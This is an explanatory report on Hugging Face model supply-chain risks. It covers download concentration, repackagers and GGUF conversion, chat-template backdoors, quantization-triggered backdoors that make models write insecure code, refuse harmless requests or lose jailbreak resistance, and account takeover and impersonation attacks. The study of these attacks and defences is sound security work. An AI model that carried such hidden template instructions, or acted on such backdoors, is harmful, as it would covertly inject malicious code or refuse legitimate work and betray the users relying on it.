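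The popular group had longer model cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 when ranked by downloads. It also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. But the differences were small. The largest was in card length, with a Cliff's delta of 0.296. This means that, ignoring ties, a random popular model has a longer card than a random unpopular one about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

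Combining the features predicted popularity better. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, ranked a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one 86% of the time. It was less good at identifying which models were popular. It found 44% of the popular models, and 61% of the models it labelled popular were correctly labelled.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove better documentation brings downloads. A longer card may well attract users, but a large company has both the staff to write one and an audience that would download its models anyway, and the study doesn't control for a publisher's reputation. Downloads may also lead to longer cards, when the owner of a popular model keeps getting the same questions and adds the answers to the card. The features all come from one day's snapshot, so nobody can tell from them whether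 the card or the downloads came first. To test whether documentation brings downloads, researchers could improve the cards of a randomly chosen half of a set of models and then compare downloads between the two halves.

The study is less informative about the most downloaded models. Its popular group contains 6,690 models, and removing the 670 most downloaded from the sample hardly changed the results. The size limit also excludes many small models. One copy of a model with 22 million parameters takes up about 90 megabytes, so the limit would have excluded a repository that held nothing else.

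### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for a user, now choose models too. If someone asks an agent for a search tool without naming a model, the agent can pick one from the hub and download it.

Hugging Face publishes each AI agent's share of agent requests made through its Python library. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code made 23.9% of these requests and OpenAI's Codex made 19.8%, while tools that Hugging Face could not identify made 37.7%. By July, Claude Code's share had risen to 44.4%, according to 华尔街见闻. The data don't include which models the agents download.

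Agents can't have caused the concentration, because their identified traffic is still small. In early July, three months after it began labelling agents' requests, Hugging Face put the total at "tens of millions of requests so far", including searches and uploads. People's programs download all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone more often than that in a single month. The labels miss a good deal of agent traffic, since the library adds one only when it detects that it is running inside an agent's software. If an agent writes a program that a company then runs on its own servers, the agent's choice of model can become the program's default, and the program's downloads look like anyone else's.

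Nobody has published evidence on whether AI agents will make downloads more concentrated. Agents learned to program from existing code, where old model names are common, and a search sorted by downloads would lead them to repositories that are already popular. But they can also compare hundreds of model cards, which few people would do, and might choose an obscure model. For routine jobs such as text search, they seem more likely to choose familiar models.

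theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* warns that an agent able to fetch and run models by itself could spread a malicious file faster than a human developer. The warning is an argument, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute where no person approves the agent's commands.

### The most downloaded and the most noticed

Only one repository is in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes for 2026. A like requires a logged-in user to click a button on the model's page, so it usually means that a person has noticed the model. The most downloaded models tend to be small, old ones that machines fetch, and the most liked are new ones that people talk about.

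From January to July, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000 downloads for each of its 5,156 likes. Kimi-K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, had about 60 per like. According to 凤凰网's account of the Fall 2026 report, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, over twice as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has received in total. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August, had 2.44 million downloads by the time of that report. At its July rate, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is downloaded that many times in seven hours.

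These comparisons somewhat favour old models, because developers have had little time to build new ones into their software. They also leave out people who use a new model through a company's online service. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) repeats the Summer report's caution that hub activity does not measure such use.

A model can nevertheless be heavily used and attract little notice. One example, from morinaga, is ms-marco-MiniLM-L6-v2, which sorts search results by relevance. It has 87 million downloads but only 301 likes, which suggests that programs fetch it and few people look at its page. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that models with many downloads were somewhat more likely to have labels that tell software how to load them, while the difference for likes was negligible. Across their whole sample, the rankings by downloads and by likes had a correlation of 0.36,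 where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so the two rankings diverge less further down the list.

An attack on the most popular models that programs download automatically would expose companies that run search and recommendation systems, software projects with automated tests, and hobbyists whose image software downloads detection models. Nobody inspects the file before a program loads it. The last time a person made a decision was when someone chose the model by name, perhaps years ago and perhaps a stranger who wrote the library they use. Unless the code specifies an exact commit, a malicious update would reach these machines the next time they fetched the model, and many of their owners couldn't say which model they depend on.

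When a repository gets many downloads because people have noticed a new model, those at risk are the developers and enthusiasts who try it in the weeks after its release. They usually look at least at the repository's page, where they can spot a misspelled account name or installation instructions that ask for something odd. Reading the page doesn't help them find a tampered chat template or altered weights, and a new model has no earlier version to compare with. An agent that picks a model may also read the page, but the publisher wrote it, and the user may never see it.

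Many people who notice a new model can't run the developer's files. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B takes about 54 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards can hold. Storing each parameter in four bits reduces that to about 14 gigabytes. People who want the smaller version often get it from a different account, so they inspect that account's page instead of Alibaba's.

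## Repackagers: re-uploads, conversions and quantized copies

The account with the most downloads of recent models is a repackager, meaning it publishes copies of models other people trained. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to lmstudio-community, which publishes copies for the desktop program LM Studio. DeepSeek is second with 9.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen has 4.6%.

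### How much passes through repackagers

Two more repackagers are in the study's top ten for that year. The account comfy, with 5.4%, prepares files for ComfyUI, an image-generation program. mlx-community, with 2.6%, converts models for MLX, Apple's software for running them on Macs. The study's text gives the three accounts' combined share as "over 22%", but the shares in its ranking add up to 24.4%. Including smaller repackagers would raise the total.

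This share counts only downloads of new repositories, which favours repackagers because a fresh copy of an old model counts as new. Over the study's full five years, lmstudio-community has 4.0% of downloads, and the other two don't reach the top ten.

The ranking of individual repositories shows the same effect. Judging by their names, seven of the ten most downloaded repositories created that year are copies. Two must be re-uploads because they contain Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. One of these also has "archive" in its name. The other five contain converted, quantized or rearranged files from the Llama, Qwen, CLIP, FLUX and Wan models. The seven copies account for 8.6% of downloads, compared with 4.6% for the three originals, all from DeepSeek.

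No repository from lmstudio-community is in that top ten. The tenth-ranked repository has 0.8% of downloads, so the account's 16.4% must be spread over at least 20 repositories. A security team that worked down a list of the most downloaded repositories could therefore miss lmstudio-community, even though it has more downloads than any other account.

Quantized models' share of downloads also grew, from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, according to the same study. These figures probably understate the change because they cover only the study's hand-examined set of 2,875 models. A repackager with hundreds of moderately popular repositories would hardly appear in that set.

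Developers make very few of the GGUF files themselves. The hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Qwen had published 54 of them, or about one in 528, according to The AI Wire's report on Hugging Face's Summer 2026 analysis. The number of repositories labelled as GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for those labelled for the Transformers library, though some of that growth may come from better labelling. By late November the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7% of all its models, according to a scan described in Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026).

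Most of these repositories probably have few users, but the successful ones get many downloads. Unsloth, a company that makes software for training models and publishes quantized copies, reports 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) reports 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for 15 notable releases from June and July combined, counting only the developers' own repositories. The hub's counting rule for GGUF files inflates Unsloth's figure, since someone who tries three sizes adds three downloads. Even a third of that figure, though, would be a higher daily rate than the 15 original releases had combined.

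Developers also build new models from the copies. Constellation Research quotes the Summer report's ranking by number of derivatives, which are new models made from an existing one. Qwen had 151,448, Google had 82,506, and Unsloth came third, ahead of Meta. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, so Unsloth must have had between about 58,000 and 82,506. These developers started from Unsloth's version instead of the original, so a fault in Unsloth's files could pass into tens of thousands of other repositories.

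### Companies, volunteers and individuals

*Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, lists four main sources of GGUF files: ggml-org, Unsloth, LM Studio Community and bartowski. The team behind llama.cpp, the program GGUF was designed for, publishes as ggml-org, and one person runs the bartowski account.

A company such as Unsloth has staff to answer complaints and a business that would suffer from a bad file. In a volunteer group such as mlx-community, many people can contribute, and a user may not know who made a particular copy. A one-person account makes it clear who made the files, but nobody else has to approve them. A careful individual may well do better work than a hurried company, so the type of account doesn't show whether a given file is sound.

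A developer endorses a copy most strongly by publishing it in its own account, as Liquid AI did with *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF*. A link from the developer's page to somebody else's copy is a weaker endorsement, since the developer may have glanced at the files once or not at all. Unsloth says it has worked directly with the teams behind Qwen3, Llama 4, Devstral, Gemma and Phi to fix bugs, but that doesn't mean those teams check the files Unsloth uploads. Most of the 28,531 Qwen conversions have no visible endorsement.

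A copy usually keeps the model's name, so only the account name before the slash distinguishes it from the original. In May 2026, Hugging Face added a "Base only" switch that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions from its list of models (Hugging Face, 2026). This helps users find the original, but someone with a small graphics card still has to choose among the quantized copies.

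### From safetensors to GGUF

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B shows what happens along the way. Alibaba publishes the weights as safetensors files. The page of Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* offers this command for running a much smaller version:

`llama serve -hf unsloth/Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_M`

The part after the colon selects one of several quantized versions. The command doesn't specify a commit, so it uses whatever version Unsloth currently has in the repository. To produce a file like this, a repackager converts and quantizes the original model, sets the template and other settings, and uploads the result.

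A conversion program reads each tensor (a named block of weights) from the safetensors files and writes it into the GGUF layout. This step does not yet shrink the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes the layout as a short header, a metadata section with settings and the chat template, then the tensors with their shapes, number types and positions.

A repackager could start from a different model than the page claims, such as one with extra training. A repackager may also remove parts for legitimate reasons. Unsloth removed a module that predicts several words ahead from its smallest Qwen3.8 versions, which saved about 500 megabytes. A user can find missing or added parts by comparing the tensors' names and shapes with the original's, but this doesn't reveal altered numbers. If the repackager also publishes an unquantized 16-bit GGUF file, the user can compare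 the numbers, after allowing for any reordering by the conversion program.

Quantization then replaces the weights with small whole numbers. For example, the four weights 0.49, −0.20, 0.11 and 0.03 might each have to become a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in four bits. The simplest method divides the largest weight by 7 to get a scale, here 0.07, then divides every weight by the scale and rounds.

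| Original weight | Divided by 0.07 | Stored number | Rebuilt weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| −0.20 | −2.86 | −3 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.11 | 1.57 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The file keeps the stored numbers and the scale, but not the original weights. The program that runs the model multiplies each stored number by the scale to get an approximate weight. Any weight between 0.105 and 0.175 would also have become a 2, so nobody can tell from the copy which value the developer's file had.

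The most common GGUF versions use a more careful method called k-quants, which Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, set out in mathematical form. It handles weights in blocks of 256 and splits each block into groups of 16 or 32. Every group gets its own scale, and some versions add an offset:

`rebuilt weight = stored number × scale + offset`

The program tries several scales for each group and looks for a low value of

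`error = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − (Qᵢ × scale + offset))²`

Here xᵢ is an original weight, Qᵢ is its stored number and wᵢ measures how much that weight matters. If all four weights in the example above matter equally and there is no offset, lowering the scale from 0.07 to 0.0685 reduces the error from 0.0019 to 0.0018. The program then rounds the scales and offsets too. In a label such as Q4_K_M, "Q4" means roughly four bits per weight, "K" means the k-quant method, and "M" means that a medium number of layers are stored more precisely.

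Unsloth goes further and chooses the number type separately for every layer. It also decides which weights matter most using a calibration file, made by running sample text through the model. Its smallest Qwen3.8 version takes up only 6.2 gigabytes, and that version's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matches the original's about 72% of the time. Even an untampered copy this small often predicts a different token from the original, which makes subtle tampering harder to notice from the answers alone.

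The repackager also has to fill in the metadata, which includes the chat template and settings. The conversion program normally copies these from the developer's files, and the repackager can edit them afterwards. The template is ordinary text, so changing it takes no model training and no access to the user's machine. It is also the easiest part for a user to check. They can extract it from the GGUF file, compare it with the developer's and ask about any difference.

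Finally, the repackager uploads the files and writes a new model card. The repackager can still change the files after that, so a check covers later downloads only if the user pins the commit hash that was checked. Local Model Watch reports that one owner rewrote the templates some days after uploading clean ones.

### Hashes and repeated conversions

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Hashes therefore work very well for checking plain re-uploads. If a copy's weights have the same hash as the developer's, the files are the same. If the original has disappeared, as can happen with models that people archive, the check still works if someone trustworthy recorded the hash beforehand.

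A GGUF file can't pass this test, because conversion rearranges the numbers even when it keeps every one, and quantization also changes them. The mismatch isn't evidence of tampering, since every legitimate conversion produces one. The GGUF file's own hash can still confirm that a download is the file the repackager uploaded, and a signature could link that file to the repackager, but neither shows that the file was made from the developer's weights.

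Repeating the conversion can link a converted copy to its original. The checker needs the exact commit of the original, the same version of the conversion software, the number type of each tensor and any calibration file. With these, the program should produce the same stored numbers. Small differences between processors could change how it rounds a weight that lies almost exactly between two steps, so it makes more sense to compare the tensors and investigate any mismatches than to require the whole file's hash to match. The checker has to compare the template and settings separately.

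Some of these ingredients are easy to get. A GGUF file lists the type of each tensor, and Unsloth publishes its calibration file. But if a repackager doesn't name the original commit or the software version, the checker has to guess, and if the repackager used private tools, an exact repeat may be impossible. Nobody seems to have published such a check of a popular community copy, though the work looks manageable for a hub or a large company.

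Without the exact settings, a checker can still rebuild the weights and measure how far they are from the originals. In the four-weight example, rounding alone never moves a weight by more than 0.035, half the scale. Real k-quants adjust the scale as they go and can exceed this limit at the edges of a group, but many weights several steps away from the originals would be suspicious. This check would expose crude retraining but would be less effective against an attacker who kept every change within about one step.

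### Which harms survive copying

A faithful copy also preserves faults in the original. The faults that reach the user depend on whether the repackager copied the files unchanged or converted them.

| Harm in the original | In a plain re-upload | In a quantized GGUF copy |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Remains | Normally disappears |
| Python files for `trust_remote_code` | Remain | Normally disappear |
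| Malicious chat template | Remains | Remains unless the repackager replaces it |
| Altered weights | Remain | Probably still have their effect |
| Weights that misbehave only after rounding | Remain, without effect | Take effect |

Code in a pickle file doesn't carry over to a GGUF copy, because the converter writes out only numbers, names and settings, and GGUF has no place for instructions for rebuilding Python objects. But the converter has to open the pickle file first. Unless its software restricts what the file can do, the code runs on the repackager's machine, which may well hold the key to an account with millions of downloads. An attacker could then use that key against people who download the copy, even though the copy contains no pickle code.

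Quantization doesn't reliably remove bad behaviour from a model's weights. It is meant to keep the model acting as before, and the process doesn't separate useful skills from planted ones. Heavy rounding might disrupt a delicate change, so planted behaviour may not always survive. But the attacks that Egashira and colleagues study depend on planted behaviour surviving the rounding, and it did in every GGUF version they tested, down to two bits per weight.

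Copying can also introduce harm that the original never had, and the template is the cheapest place to do it.

### Poisoned chat templates

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), written for the security company Pillar Security, demonstrated this with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a small language model. Fogel left the weights alone and changed the template inside the GGUF file. The model told jokes and answered general questions as usual, but when a user asked for HTML, the language of web pages, a hidden instruction led it to put a malicious script into the page. A developer who published that page would pass the script on to every visitor.

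A filter that checks the user's message misses the hidden instruction, because the template adds it after the check. The scanners on the hub at the time, from Protect AI and JFrog, searched model files for malicious code, not for instructions in plain English.

Even a careful user could also miss a poisoned template, because Hugging Face displayed only the template of the first file in a GGUF repository. These repositories usually contain several quantized versions, each in its own file with its own template. An attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a poisoned one in the four-bit version that most people want.

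Fogel reported this to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company answered that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. But users had no easy way to review the embedded templates, because LM Studio's program loaded them without showing them in its search screen.

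The post describes a demonstration on one model and gives no success rates, and Pillar Security markets a product that detects such files. Local Model Watch reports that later tests by Fogel and colleagues, in 2026, covered 18 models and four programs for running them, with hidden instructions that responded to certain phrases or took over an agent's tools. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* explains that the method transfers easily because the programs automatically load the template from the same file as the weights.

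A template can be even more dangerous if a program processes it unsafely. Fogel credits Patrick Peng with discovering in 2024 that a malicious template could run code on the machine while the model was loading. A GGUF file is safer than a pickle file, but it can still carry an attack.

Defending against a malicious template is simpler than defending against altered weights. Users can inspect the template in the exact file they plan to run, not just the one on the web page. Normal templates contain conditions, such as those for handling a list of tools, but a condition that looks for a particular word in the user's question is suspicious. Users can also override the embedded template with the `--chat-template-file` option in llama.cpp or the TEMPLATE setting in Ollama. Fogel considers models with tool use, step-by-step reasoning or image input the most likely targets, because they often need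 unusual templates, in which an extra line attracts less attention.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

In some attacks, an innocent repackager makes a faithful copy of an original that looks fine, yet the copy is harmful. In the rounding example, 0.11 and 0.17 both become 2. Two originals can differ in this way in most of their weights and still produce the same quantized copy. An attacker can exploit this by publishing an original that behaves well but becomes harmful when quantized.

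*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), also led by Egashira, first showed this for language models. It dealt with simple rounding methods that users apply on their own machines. With these methods, an attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. In k-quants, the scale depends on all the weights in a group, so an attacker can't calculate exact limits, and it was unclear whether the extra complexity offered any protection.

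*Mind the Gap* found that GGUF's complexity gave little protection against attack. Egashira and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in nine GGUF versions, using approximate limits on the weights during training. They trained the models to write insecure code, refuse harmless requests, or mention McDonald's. These results are for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the attack targeted the popular Q4_K_M version.

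| Measure | Untouched original | Attacked original | Its Q4_K_M copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the untouched original, so anyone comparing the two would have had a reason to prefer it. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the model from the insecure-code attack scored 65.7 at full precision and 64.6 after quantization, against 65.9 for the untouched original. The main results don't include a quantized copy of the untouched model for comparison, but ordinary rounding can't plausibly explain a fast-food chain appearing in 87% of answers.

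The attacker doesn't need to know which version people will choose. An attack designed for all nine versions at once was weaker but still effective. Between 11.3% and 44.4% of the code from the quantized copies had no detected flaws. In another test, on small models, the attacked originals resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, about as well as untouched ones or better. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time on the attacked original and 92.0% of the time on its four-bit copy.

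The attack didn't transfer equally well to other quantization methods. With two widely used alternatives, HQQ and GPTQ, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still wrote code that was much less secure after quantization, but it mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of answers. The experiments also don't cover models as large as Qwen3.8-27B. They focus on k-quants in one release of llama.cpp, so they don't show how well the attack would work against Unsloth's layer-by-layer choices and calibration data.

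The attacker also has to publish the original model. Someone without access to Alibaba's account can't alter Alibaba's own Qwen3.8, so they would have to release a fine-tuned version and hope that people want a smaller copy of it. Egashira and colleagues expect an honest third party to make that copy, since k-quants take more computing than simple rounding. The harmful file would then appear under a trusted repackager's name without the attacker needing access to the repackager's account.

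Repeating the conversion would not help here, because it would confirm that the copy is correct. Somebody has to test the quantized model itself. Unsloth already does something similar to measure quality, giving the original and the copy the same 300 prompts and comparing the next 32 tokens. That comparison would probably expose a copy that kept bringing up McDonald's, but it might miss one that wrote insecure code only in rare situations.

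Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can also break the attack. Egashira and colleagues found noise levels that restored the security of the code the quantized models wrote, with little loss of ability. But the right level differed by a factor of ten between two models, and they found it only by trial and error. Noise also makes a conversion harder to reproduce unless the repackager publishes the random numbers or the seed that generated them.

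### What repackagers contribute

Avoiding community copies would be safer in some respects, but it would leave users unable to run many models. According to The AI Wire, llama.cpp now has GGUF builds of models with up to about 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model that size would take about 5.6 terabytes. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems, closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code, so the team ran a quantized copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

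Programmers as well as hobbyists now use these files. Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, explains that llama.cpp already powers programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and Jan. Since September, Transformers can also run GGUF files efficiently. It could open them from 2024 on, but it expanded the weights to full size in memory, so quantization saved no memory. The first version of the efficient support works on recent Macs with the Qwen3.5 family of designs, and Unsloth's page labels its Qwen3.8-27B files as part of that family.

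Repackagers also find mistakes that developers miss. Unsloth reports that it fixed problems in Qwen3.5's chat template that affected tool use. The corrected copy worked better than the developer's release. Conversion to GGUF also removes pickle code, so a copy from a careful repackager can be safer to load than an old original.

The established accounts have reputations to protect. Unsloth has about 34,600 followers on the hub, and its Qwen3.8-27B page has 125 discussions, where users can report odd behaviour. A deliberate attack would probably ruin the company once someone traced it. Reputation protects much less against a repackager's honest mistakes or against someone else breaking into its systems. In October 2026, Fogel disclosed a flaw in Unsloth's model loader that allowed arbitrary code to run.

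One of the simplest checks on a repackaged model is to compare its template with the developer's, but a difference is not always a warning sign, because good repackagers correct templates. A user who finds a difference has to work out what the new lines do. Repackagers could make this much easier by publishing their changes next to the original with a reason for each, which would also let the developer adopt the repairs.

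## How an attacker can reach many users

An attacker can reach people through a hub by changing files they already fetch, which is a takeover, or by publishing a new repository that looks like a trusted one, which is impersonation. A simple formula makes the two comparable:

`expected victims = D × T × s × c`

D is the number of downloads per hour, T is the number of hours until someone removes the malicious files, s is the share of downloaders who run the harmful part, and c is the chance that the attacker manages to upload the files. For a takeover, c is the chance of gaining control of the repository. For an impostor, it is close to 1 because anyone can open an account.

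Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over a repository with 1,000 downloads an hour. If the takeover succeeds, the harmful files stay up for five hours and one downloader in ten runs the harmful part. The expected number of victims is 1,000 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 10. An impostor repository that gets two downloads an hour and stays online for 50 hours also has 10 expected victims if one downloader in ten runs the harmful part. But the impostor reaches roughly 10 people every time, while the takeover fails 49 times out of 50 and otherwise affects about 500 people. A criminal who wants a steady income might therefore prefer impersonation, while hub operators who want to avoid a disaster have more reason to fear a takeover.

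Public download counts give a first estimate of D. In July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the busiest repository on Hugging Face, received about 355,000 requests an hour. The median repository among the 3,000 busiest received 274 an hour. An attacker who controlled the median repository would need about 108 days to get as many requests as the busiest one gets in two hours.

The formula counts requests rather than machines, so it counts one victim many times if that victim is a test server that restarts all day. It therefore overstates the damage from a long takeover. Nearly all machines that contact the hub every day will fetch the malicious version within the first day, and their later requests add no new victims.

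The share s depends on the kind of harm. Altered weights or a poisoned chat template affect almost everyone who runs the model, whereas a malicious Python file normally works only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. A software flaw can suddenly change s. In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library that let an ordinary loading command run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` turned off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). On machines with that flaw, s for a malicious repository could rise from a minority of users to nearly all.

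The four factors also affect one another. A popular repository has a higher D, but its owner may protect it better, which lowers c, and more people may notice a change, which lowers T. Concentration helps an attacker only if D rises by more than the other factors fall. The table gives rough estimates for five routes.

| Route | Downloads per hour | Time until removal | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
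| Takeover of a popular repository | Up to hundreds of thousands | Probably hours | Low |
| Impersonation | Usually few | Hours to weeks | Nearly certain |
| Impersonation with forged popularity | More, but hard to measure | About a day in the best-known case | Nearly certain |
| Publishing as a trusted repackager | Tens of thousands after a big release | Unknown | Low, or slow to earn |
| Compromise of the hub | Millions | Unknown | Low |

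### Taking over a popular repository

The best-documented takeover of very popular software happened on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A maintainer known as qix received an email that appeared to come from npm support and asked for an update to the account's two-factor login. qix followed the instructions, which gave the attackers access. On September 8, 2025, they published malicious versions of 18 packages, including debug, which prints diagnostic messages, and chalk, which colours text in a terminal. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* says these versions were available for about two hours. In Harel's (2025) timeline, the first appeared at 13:16 UTC and a public alert followed at about 15:20.

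The 18 packages together normally had more than two billion downloads a week, or about 24 million every two hours. According to *Massive NPM Supply Chain Attack Targets Crypto Users* (2025), debug alone had 357.6 million a week, about six times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The number of malicious copies downloaded in two hours was certainly lower than 24 million, since many projects record the exact versions they use and don't pick up new ones automatically.

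The thieves seem to have made almost nothing. An early analysis quoted by LWN (2025), a news site for open-source software, put the theft at about five cents in one cryptocurrency and $20 in another. The malicious code targeted cryptocurrency transactions, so there was nothing to steal from the great majority of programs that contained it, and s was tiny even though D was enormous. One LWN reader objected that the analysis came from a site that favours cryptocurrency and didn't explain its estimate. The figure also leaves out the hours that companies spent checking their systems.

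A payload that stole credentials could have done far more damage in the same two hours, because nearly all developers' machines hold credentials, while few handle cryptocurrency. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models, for several hours, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). That attack may have exposed 500,000 passwords and keys.

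Attackers compromised all 18 npm packages by deceiving one maintainer. Sonatype's *npm Chalk and Debug Packages Hit in Software Supply Chain Attack* argues that attackers choose such maintainers deliberately, because a single project with few resources can give them access to millions of developers. Hugging Face has the same weakness, since individuals run some of its most downloaded accounts.

Attackers can also use leaked access tokens, which are keys that let a program act for an account. Developers sometimes publish them by accident in their code. In late 2023, Lasso Security found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face tokens in public places. Some of them allowed changes to models from large organisations, including Meta. This was a research finding rather than an attack, but it showed that the chance of compromise was then much higher for some famous repositories than their owners would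 have guessed.

### Claiming an abandoned account name

Attackers can take over some repositories without deceiving a maintainer or stealing a key. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, its name became available again. A stranger could register the name, recreate the old repositories under it and receive every request that programs still sent to them.

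If an owner deleted the account, programs that requested its models got an error, and many users presumably noticed and changed their code. The danger was greater when an owner first moved the models to another account, as a company might after a merger. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs kept working. When a stranger then registered the old name, the redirect stopped and the same requests went to the stranger's files, with no interruption that users could see.

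Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers start a model from a catalogue. Both catalogues still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers claimed an abandoned account name, published a replacement model containing their own code, and deployed it, which gave them access to the environment running the model. Google had isolated that environment from most of its cloud. On Microsoft's service, the researchers gained the permissions of the deployed model's server, a starting point for reaching the rest of a customer's systems. They removed the code after the demonstration.

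They also searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, and found thousands of projects that referred to model names anyone could claim. Some were well known, and at least one used such a name as a default setting. Kaggle, a Google site for data scientists, also listed several vulnerable models. Someone who used one of these services could have received a malicious model without visiting Hugging Face.

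Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano still considered the wider problem unsolved when their report came out that September.

For a free name, c is close to 1. D is much harder to estimate, because the report gives no download figures for the abandoned models. Most of the busiest repositories have active owners, so an attacker can't take them over this way. But a model that has moved to a new account may be very popular, and old scripts may still request it by its former name. The public download count doesn't show how many requests use the old name.

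Because downloads are concentrated, an attacker has a short list of accounts to try to take over. Taking over one lets them reach many machines without persuading the owners of anything. The list is public, so the hub and the account owners can also see where an attack would do the most harm. Many of the most downloaded models are several years old and have little reason to change, so an unexpected new version is suspicious, but this helps only if someone is watching for new versions.

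### Impersonating a well-known developer

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds personal information in text so that a program can remove it. Within about two weeks, an account called Open-OSS had a repository with the same name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's model card was a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation.

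The important difference was in the installation instructions, which told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing an error. The attack therefore affected only Windows users who followed the instructions. Viewing the page or downloading the files was safe as long as the user didn't run the script.

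People trusted the copy largely because it used OpenAI's name. An unknown developer would have needed a good description and some evidence that the model worked, but the copy could take both from OpenAI. The release was also so new that few people would have known its exact address. Attracting downloads with a copy of a model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is harder, because the programs that fetch it already contain the correct name and don't download a copy with a different one.

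Attackers have imitated whole companies as well as single models. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes fake organisation accounts on Hugging Face with names that match or resemble those of known firms. A visitor who trusts the account name may trust everything in the account.

Pluto Security reported a larger campaign in October 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article about the findings, reports that seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories in two waves that began in September. The accounts claimed to offer small test versions of Qwen2, one of Alibaba's language models. The attackers targeted owners of servers with graphics cards, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency.

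The most downloaded of the fake repositories, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the repository's code installed a mining program that was disguised as part of the operating system and restarted when someone stopped it. Some versions also let the attacker control the machine remotely. By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, nearly 90% of the campaign's total of just over 32,000.

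Pluto Security warned that downloads should not be counted as infections, and estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That is about 250 times the first estimate for the npm theft, even though the npm packages had far more downloads. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. If so, the attack disrupted the target only briefly and earned the attacker almost nothing from those machines.

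Removing the repositories didn't end the campaign. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts from the first wave after complaints, and 19 new repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy in another account was still available. For a persistent impostor, T should cover the lifetime of the whole series of repositories, not just one of them.

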